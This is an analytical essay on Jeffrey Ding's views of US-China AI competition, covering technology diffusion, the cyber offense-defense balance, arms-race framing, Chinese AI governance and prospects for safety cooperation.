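When Docker described the country of geniuses, Ding said that its believers stop at the point where the geniuses produce ideas, which is where his own account starts. Somebody would still have to turn those ideas into useful applications in industries that may not be ready for them. He expects this process to be "a lot more jagged" than people in AI companies believe or want others to believe.

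Cyberattacks seem like one way an early lead could be decisive, because an attacker doesn't need its victims to adopt anything. Ding said that well-informed people in American policy circles mention them more often than recursive self-improvement. In their scenario, the first country to automate its cyber operations could completely disable an adversary.

His counterexample is Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant and came to light in 2010. The plant's control systems were air-gapped, meaning they had no connection to outside networks, so someone had to carry the software in. The attackers needed intelligence from human sources at the site and, by Ding's account, built a replica of the centrifuge facility. He cited Rebecca Slayton, whose article *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (2017) estimates what Stuxnet cost each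 side. Ding said that writing the software was a very small part of the expense.

Slayton concludes that Stuxnet very likely cost the attackers much more than the defenders, but she also estimates that each side valued success at roughly a hundred times what it spent. A government that wants something that badly will pay for the spies and the replica. The need for people on the ground is a better argument against a sudden knockout than the price is, because it makes such an operation slow and hard to repeat against hundreds of targets at once.

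On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, published a result that bears on Ding's scepticism. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models, without human help, compromised the institute's hardest simulated company network in every run they completed. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. The network was hardened and had no deliberately planted way in. However, no defenders responded to the attack, the models' safeguards were off, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start.

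These conditions matter, but the speed of improvement is hard to dismiss. No model had beaten even the institute's small, weakly defended network until April. Ordinary companies and many public services run on connected networks, and an attacker who could break into thousands of them cheaply would have real power over a country. The result is much weaker evidence about air-gapped systems. AI has made the software cheaper, but by Ding's estimate software was already the cheap part of Stuxnet, and $168 would not cover recruiting someone inside an enrichment plant. Overpowering a nuclear-armed rival would require disabling some of its most isolated systems.

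Ding also argued that AI would help defenders. He drew on Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe's *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), which examines what happens when attackers and defenders both put more resources into a conflict. In software, more effort on both sides at first helps attackers, who find unfixed flaws. With enough effort, the advantage can shift to defenders, because they find and fix nearly all the flaws before anyone can use them.

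Ding told Docker that this scaling favours the defender "in all of these future AI scenarios", but his argument doesn't support so broad a claim. Defenders gain the advantage only after a stage that favours attackers, and only if both sides have the tools. In the case of a decisive lead, one side has much better tools. Finding a flaw also doesn't protect hospitals, utilities and small businesses until they install the repair. By Ding's own theory of diffusion, this should be slow, so there could be a dangerous period even if defenders win in the end.

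### One system or many services?

Advanced AI is easier to monopolize if it is a single system. Ding said that believers in a one-company future imagine Anthropic or DeepMind opening a box one day and finding a superintelligent agent inside. He prefers the picture in Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), which he read at Oxford and counts among the biggest influences on his thinking. In this picture, which Drexler calls comprehensive AI services, advanced AI arrives as many specialised services, each excellent at a limited task, because customers pay for limited tasks. Ding compares it to an app store. Different countries might lead in different services, so no one would control them all.

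Docker pointed out that companies were already selling general chatbots, which could write notes, make images and plan holidays. Ding answered that this was one service, a sort of office assistant, and that a factory would still want a dedicated system to inspect its products. He added that nobody would want Google's Gemini to drive a car. When Docker asked about models that write scientific papers or plan drug development, Ding said "maybe", then gave the example of Perplexity, a search company that builds its product on models from several developers, including DeepSeek's R1.

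So far, general-purpose models have done more than he expected, and "office assistant" is no longer a useful description of them. GPT-6 Astra, one of the two models that broke into the British institute's network, also helped an engineer decode an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals in six hours, as AFP reported in *'Mixed feelings': AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026). General models now also work as agents, often finishing software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

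Ding was right that specialised products would survive. Factories still train small vision models to spot defects, and many companies sell products built on someone else's model. But this spreads power less widely than he suggests, because a thousand apps may depend on three or four models. App stores are also an awkward comparison, since two American companies run the ones on most phones outside China.

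Competition between developers of general models has prevented a monopoly so far. In November 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked a model from Anthropic first and one from OpenAI second. In hacking, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first to beat the British institute's smaller network, and OpenAI's models beat the hardest network less than eight months later. No company has kept a lead for long, but the companies that have taken the lead are American, so one country is more likely to hold it than one company.

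Drexler's picture also doesn't support Ding on compounding, because recursive improvement doesn't require a self-contained superintelligent agent. Drexler expected AI services to automate AI research, with better tools producing better tools across a whole organisation and people still involved. METR's findings at Anthropic look rather like that.

### How quickly could the economy use it?

Ding agreed with Docker that software should spread faster than electricity did, because it needs no new factories or power lines. This weakens his argument less than it seems, because his theory attributes most of the delay to training people and reorganising work, which take just as long however quickly the software is distributed.

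Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make this argument more fully in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which Ding said was close to his own view. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed a great deal. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and adoption, which is limited by how fast people and institutions change. In their example, 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but so infrequently that it assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours.

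The gap between AI's abilities and its use became much more striking in autumn 2026. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) presents a proof by its models of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The models found the proof on 18 October, and a version in Lean, a language for checking proofs by computer, was ready the next day. But in McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), published in August, only 37% of surveyed companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit.

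These facts fit Ding's view and the normal-technology view well, though the survey came before the latest models, and profits are an imperfect measure because competition can force companies to pass the gains on to customers. A proof is useful as soon as it is correct, without anyone first having to retrain a sales department or replace an old hospital computer system.

AI research, however, is more like mathematics than like a hospital. Much of it happens in software, researchers can test many results quickly, and the companies building the models employ the people who use them. Diffusion within these companies might take weeks. An AI developer could therefore speed up its own work enormously while most businesses were still deciding what to buy, and the historical delays Ding relies on would do little to prevent this. Those delays would matter once the developer or its government wanted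 chip factories, power stations or weapons, which other people have to build.

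## Is it an arms race, and is there room for cooperation?

Docker began the interview by asking whether China and the United States are in an AI arms race. In an arms race, two rival states build up their armed forces unusually fast, each because the other is doing so. Ding accepts that the two countries are rivals and each wants better AI than the other. But he said people wrongly imagine AI weapons as "discrete, countable, bomb-like technologies". American politicians during the Cold War could argue about a "missile gap" because analysts could count missiles. Ding expects AI to spread through many military systems and civilian industries, which leaves nothing similar to count.

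He already held this view in the Future of Life Institute's *China's AI Superpower Dream with Jeffrey Ding* (2019). There he compared the missile race with the nineteenth-century contest between Britain and France over ironclad warships, where each side could also count the other's fleet. He thought the real competition in AI was over which country could best absorb advances from abroad and spread them through its economy.

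The objection works against the missile comparison, but arms races aren't always about numbers. States have also raced to build faster aircraft and quieter submarines, and better targeting software could be a similar case. Governments do count advanced AI chips, though most of them end up in civilian data centres. A better reason to doubt the label may be that, as *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* argues, no government or company has a clear idea of what "winning" would look like.

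### The case for calling it a race

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, the congressional body that heard Ding's testimony, disagreed with him in its November 2024 report. *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024) argues that whichever country leads in key technologies will tip the balance of power, particularly where moving first brings an advantage. China's leaders seem to take the contest just as seriously. Williams (2025) quotes Xi Jinping calling technology the "front line and main battlefield of international competition". Xi also spoke about AI to the Politburo on 25 April 2025, the day Ding's interview came out. Chhabra (2025), a former Biden White House official, told the Senate that Xi's remarks showed a party that knows where it is behind and is "mobilizing vast national resources" to catch up.

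Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that AI will soon be powerful enough to alter the balance of power among nations, so time to set the terms of the competition is limited. In his reply, ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, Ding quotes the company's claim that a government with a new military capability could put it into the field "in weeks, not years". He also quotes Amodei's earlier argument that China could win even from a position of equality, because it could direct more talent and money to military uses and has a larger industrial base.

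Most of this case holds despite Ding's objection, because it doesn't depend on being able to count AI weapons. Both governments want to lead, each reacts to the other, and better AI would help any army. Williams expects the contest to last for decades, and Ding could accept that too. The deadline is harder to defend, because it depends on how quickly an army can put a new model to use.

Some of the people promoting the idea of an AI race also profit from it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes technology companies using the Chinese threat in newspaper ads and congressional hearings to argue for export controls, military partnerships and lighter regulation. Ding predicted something like this in 2019, when he said important actors would treat China as a bogeyman whatever its real abilities. The companies' financial interest is a good reason to check their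 evidence, though their claims may still be true.

### How armies absorb a general-purpose technology

Ding's military argument comes from *Engines of Power* (2023), which he wrote with Allan Dafoe. Most theories of military innovation deal with fairly narrow technologies, such as nuclear weapons or aircraft carriers. Ding and Dafoe argue that general-purpose technologies affect armed forces more broadly, later and less directly, partly by making the whole economy more productive. They also expect armed forces to benefit more if they can draw on a strong domestic industry in the technology.

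Their main case is electricity, which took decades to change warfare. By Ding's account, it mainly affected communication, transport and logistics, not eye-catching weapons. The Chinese military's use of AI partly fits this pattern. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, reports in a public comment (FDD, 2025) that China uses AI in its weapons platforms, but also to help run military hospitals, plan logistics and let officers with no combat experience practise command in simulations.

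Ding also doubts that China would be quicker to put AI to military use. In a paper on civil-military integration, he measures how far defence and commercial industries share research, technical know-how, infrastructure and investment. He concludes that China is well behind the United States, although many people in Washington believe the opposite. Chinese assessments of the gap match his.

As evidence for "weeks", Anthropic cites the war in Ukraine, where the cycle of developing and testing weapons has shrunk to that length. Ding responds that people have exaggerated how much AI the drones there use. He also points to an OpenAI experiment in which three engineers built a software product without writing any code by hand. For a time they spent every Friday cleaning up "AI slop", and they had to redesign their jobs around supervising AI agents. An army would find such changes much harder to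 make than a team of three would.

That example also supports the opposing view, since three people did build a working product this way. Electricity is a good guide to military uses of AI that require new equipment and retrained soldiers, but a poor guide to cyber operations, where an attacker can use a new model without first building anything.

### Each side overrates the other's plan

The missile gap was imaginary. In 1961, American satellite photographs helped show that the Soviet Union had only a handful of long-range missiles. If Ding is right that AI has no equivalent of the missile, photographs won't settle the argument about AI, and exaggerated fears could last longer.

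Ding thinks such fears are already common. In *The Misperception Spiral in US-China tech policy competition*, published as ChinAI issue 292 on 16 December 2024, he argues that each government overestimates how coordinated the other's AI policy is, which makes its own efforts seem inadequate.

Ding told Docker about an article by two researchers at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government think tank. They had noticed that the Biden administration kept a list of about 20 critical and emerging technologies and that other American agencies kept similar lists, and they took this as proof of a "whole of government" strategy. Ding found this funny. He said the White House, the Department of Energy and the Pentagon all had different lists, some entries were far broader than others, and nobody had a systematic method for choosing them. Silverado, a Washington think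 tank, makes a similar complaint about the lists the United States uses against foreign threats, calling the process well-intentioned but poorly coordinated.

Trivium China, a research firm, reported in March 2026 that China's new five-year plan calls for a national list of critical and emerging technologies, an idea it described as "straight from Washington's playbook".

Americans often make the same mistake about China by treating its 2017 AI plan as the start of a national campaign. Ding said in 2019 that companies and cities such as Shenzhen had already begun investing and that the central government was joining them. Responsibility is still divided. Sheehan's *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* explains that China's planning commission leads on spreading AI through the economy, the industry ministry leads on industrial uses, and the science ministry now concentrates on long-term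 strategy. The internet regulator issues rules that the industry ministry co-signs.

One translated article can't show how widespread the misperception is in Beijing, but other Chinese writing suggests that it isn't unique. In August 2026 Fudan University published an interview with a Chinese scholar who saw Trump's repeal of Biden's AI orders as a shift from restricting China to contesting the whole global AI market, not as a relaxation. The scholar has a point. After a dialogue between American and Chinese participants, the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (2025) noted in an October consensus document that America's AI Action Plan openly calls for technological dominance. American policy could therefore be badly coordinated and still do most of what China fears.

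How much this matters depends on what motivates Beijing. Scobell and He (2026) argue that China has no master plan for world domination and acts largely from fear that the United States wants to break up the country and end Communist Party rule. If so, American measures meant to slow China would confirm that fear, and China's response would look like aggression to Washington. Chhabra instead sees a "revolutionary geopolitical ambition". If he is right, better information about the other side would do little to calm either government.

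### Safety in two languages

Ding thinks Chinese and American developers have much in common on safety. He told Docker that Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment had found many parallels between Chinese companies' safety commitments and those that companies made at the international summits that began in Britain in November 2023. Ding had seen something similar in Chinese companies' safety papers, whose writers often try to adapt what Google, Anthropic and OpenAI are doing. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), including Ding, looked for common ground in more than 40 policy and corporate documents from the two countries.

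Documents are fairly weak evidence of what companies do. In 2019, Ding said that AI principles "don't have teeth" unless someone enforces them.

Companies offering generative AI in China must enter an algorithm registry, which requires a security assessment and information about their training data. Ding said that by some accounts the idea for the registry came from an initiative in New York state. He also mentioned a draft AI law proposed by scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, parts of which closely resemble the EU's AI Act.

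However, two Chinese terms make the similarities look greater than they are. *Anquan* means both safety and security, so a reader can't always tell whether a rule is about preventing accidents or stopping misuse. *Jiazhi duiqi* translates as "value alignment", which Western AI researchers use to mean getting powerful AI systems to follow human intentions. In China it sometimes means keeping a language model from producing anything politically sensitive. The political meaning is still in use. In January 2026, *China Chatbot*, Lingua Sinica's newsletter on Chinese AI and media, covered what it called the "Positive Messaging" alignment of Alibaba's Qwen. Anyone who compares documents by counting mentions of safety or alignment will therefore overestimate how much they agree.

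Some recent Chinese statements are clearer. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes Xi telling a 2026 AI forum that China and others must "ensure that AI is always under human control". MIRI, an American research institute that has long warned about advanced AI, collected such statements to show that China is willing to cooperate, so its selection probably isn't representative. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI* describes a meeting where a Chinese expert said that artificial general intelligence interests some people in China but does not drive Party policy. Officials can worry about losing control of AI without organising their economy around building the most powerful system.

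China's AI rules have also expanded. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, Brian Tse, who runs the Beijing safety organisation Concordia AI, described requirements to test models before release and label AI-generated content. By mid-2026, China had also drafted a regulation requiring ethics reviews for AI that could endanger people or sway public opinion, according to ETO's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026).

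Enforcement may change over time. Singer and Sheehan (2025) argue in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* that Chinese policy has moved between control and growth since 2017, depending on how strong the leadership thinks China's technology and economy are. China also had less capacity for independent testing than its rules might suggest. In June 2025 the Carnegie Endowment described China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes as a coalition of existing organisations that represented China abroad and advised the government but did not appear set up to test frontier models itself.

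### Who reads whom

Chinese researchers learn about American safety practice easily because they follow American AI closely. Their attention extends well beyond new models. *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, discusses Anthropic's job advertisements for geopolitical analysts. In ChinaTalk's *China Reacts to Anthropic-DoW*, a Chinese commentator on Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon traces Amodei's views to effective altruism and longtermism.

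People as well as ideas have moved between the two countries. Ding cited AnnaLee Saxenian's work on "brain circulation", in which Chinese engineers study or work abroad and then return to found companies. He called Microsoft Research Asia, in Beijing, Microsoft's second most important laboratory. He and Sheehan had tracked students from Chinese universities who had internships or fellowships there, and found that many went to the United States while many others stayed to start companies. According to a Chinese article translated in ChinAI issue 289, two of the five companies that produced the most Chinese AI entrepreneurs were foreign.

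Commentators emphasized that DeepSeek's researchers mostly went to Chinese universities. Ding told Docker that he wouldn't be surprised if many of them had worked for American companies in China, such as Microsoft, though this was a guess he had not researched. Both could be true, since a graduate of Peking University could train at Microsoft without leaving Beijing.

These links are under strain. In March 2026, the Hoover Institution listed a South China Morning Post report that China was urging a boycott of a top American AI conference over a sanctions-related ban.

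Ding's newsletter is meant to improve the flow of information in the other direction. He told Docker that he learns most from stories about ordinary people. Chinese internet users joke about "artificial challenged intelligence", a pun on the Chinese term for AI. One example is a billboard that used facial recognition to shame jaywalkers and mistakenly displayed the face of a person in a bus advertisement. Other translations show people asking how to delete their facial data, and even think tanks linked to the government and the Party run surveys on the subject. These stories help correct the idea that the Chinese public simply accepts surveillance, though Ding picks them because they interest him.

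Ding's translations also helped him develop the idea of a diffusion deficit. One translation, about a company trying to use computer vision to find defects on production lines, gave a defect rate of 1% in China, compared with 0.2 or 0.3% in Germany, Switzerland and Japan. Ding noticed that it was often Chinese writers who said their country was far behind. They know the factories better than foreigners do, but those who want more money or attention for their industry also have reason to stress its failings.

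Machines can do part of this work. Ding first runs articles through Google Translate, and Sinification, another newsletter on Chinese debates, published a lightly edited machine translation as *China's AI Path and the Needham Question* (2025). But Ding said translation and analysis are only about half the job, and finding an article worth translating is the harder half. Scout, a tool described in ETO's *Xi speaks on AI* (2025), helps readers find Chinese-language news and commentary on technology. In 2026 Ding still chose articles by scanning his usual sources himself, as he explains in ChinAI's *Around the Horn (26th episode)*.

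### The 2026 dialogue

American and Chinese officials held one round of government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. At Davos in January 2026, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for the official dialogue to be revived. The newsletter *AI Safety in China* reported that a new official dialogue was launched around the time of Trump's visit to Beijing that May. Just before the summit, the *People's Daily* called AI safety a challenge the two countries share. During the visit, Anthropic published its paper on staying ahead of China (Sherwood News, *Anthropic really doesn't want the US to help China with AI*, 2026).

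Even with political support, the talks face a practical problem. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that neither government has an institution that can test models and also has authority over national security and diplomacy. Ding's point that people overestimate how well governments coordinate applies here too, and the lack of coordination makes cooperation harder. Each delegation may expect the other to speak for its whole government, even though that government has no single position.

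Ding's research on nuclear weapons offers a guide to what the two sides could share. In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), he asks why countries sometimes help rivals make their weapons safer and sometimes refuse. The United States shared basic safety technology with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s, but withheld more complex technology from China in the 1990s. It shared complex technology with Russia between 1994 and 2007 through a programme of joint technical work. Ding concludes that complex safety technology depends on tacit knowledge, which scientists will pass on only once they trust each other not to expose secrets.

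If AI safety resembles the complex cases, meetings between diplomats will achieve little unless researchers also work together for years. A simpler first step would be a way for each side to tell the other when an AI system has gone wrong. A paper from Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, warns that governments may increasingly mistake system failures for hostile acts.

Ding argues that tighter chip export controls will undermine cooperation, especially if the two countries ever want to verify agreements with monitoring built into the chips. He accepts that the controls may still be worth it. He is more doubtful that a large American lead would make AI safer, and cites a theoretical model by Armstrong and colleagues. In that model, when each team knows only its own capability, adding teams raises the danger at low levels of capability but reduces it at high levels. That result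 is about the number of competitors, though, so it provides little evidence on whether one of them should be far ahead.

In 2025 China also proposed a permanent international body, the World AI Cooperation Organization. East View Press' *AI for Good*, a translated Chinese commentary, presents this as part of an effort to stop AI becoming "a game of the rich countries and the wealthy". The United States plans to export its chips, models and standards to allies. The proposed body could help poorer countries gain access to AI, but it would also give China a way to compete with the United States for the same users.

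### Can safety rules help a technology spread?

Ding suggested that sensible safety regulation might speed up diffusion over the long run. He pointed to steamboat explosions in the first industrial revolution and to the public's early fear of electricity. By his account, Theodore Roosevelt had electricity installed in the White House to show that it was safe. He seems to have the wrong president, since the installation is usually dated to 1891, under Benjamin Harrison, a decade before Roosevelt took office. Even if the story were accurate, it would show a president reassuring the public by example rather than the effect of regulation.

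The history of steamboats doesn't clearly support him either. They had spread along American rivers for decades before Congress passed an effective inspection law in 1852, so inspection can't explain their early success. It may have made later passengers more willing to travel.

Ding's later research has better examples. In *Reputation Collectives* (2026), he and Dennis Li ask how China achieved remarkable safety records in civil aviation and nuclear power, when many analysts expected it to be the most likely source of a major accident. An accident at one company in these industries damages the reputation of all the others, and Ding and Li argue that this gives international industry associations a reason to help their weakest members improve. Chinese air travel has grown enormously under strict safety standards, so such standards don't have to prevent growth. It is less certain that AI companies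 share a reputation in the same way, because a customer who distrusts one chatbot can easily switch to another.

The kind of rule must also matter, since Ding lists China's early demand that developers verify the truth of their training data as one of the things that slow diffusion. A hospital might be more willing to buy an AI system that an independent laboratory has tested, but it couldn't buy one if no developer could satisfy the rules.
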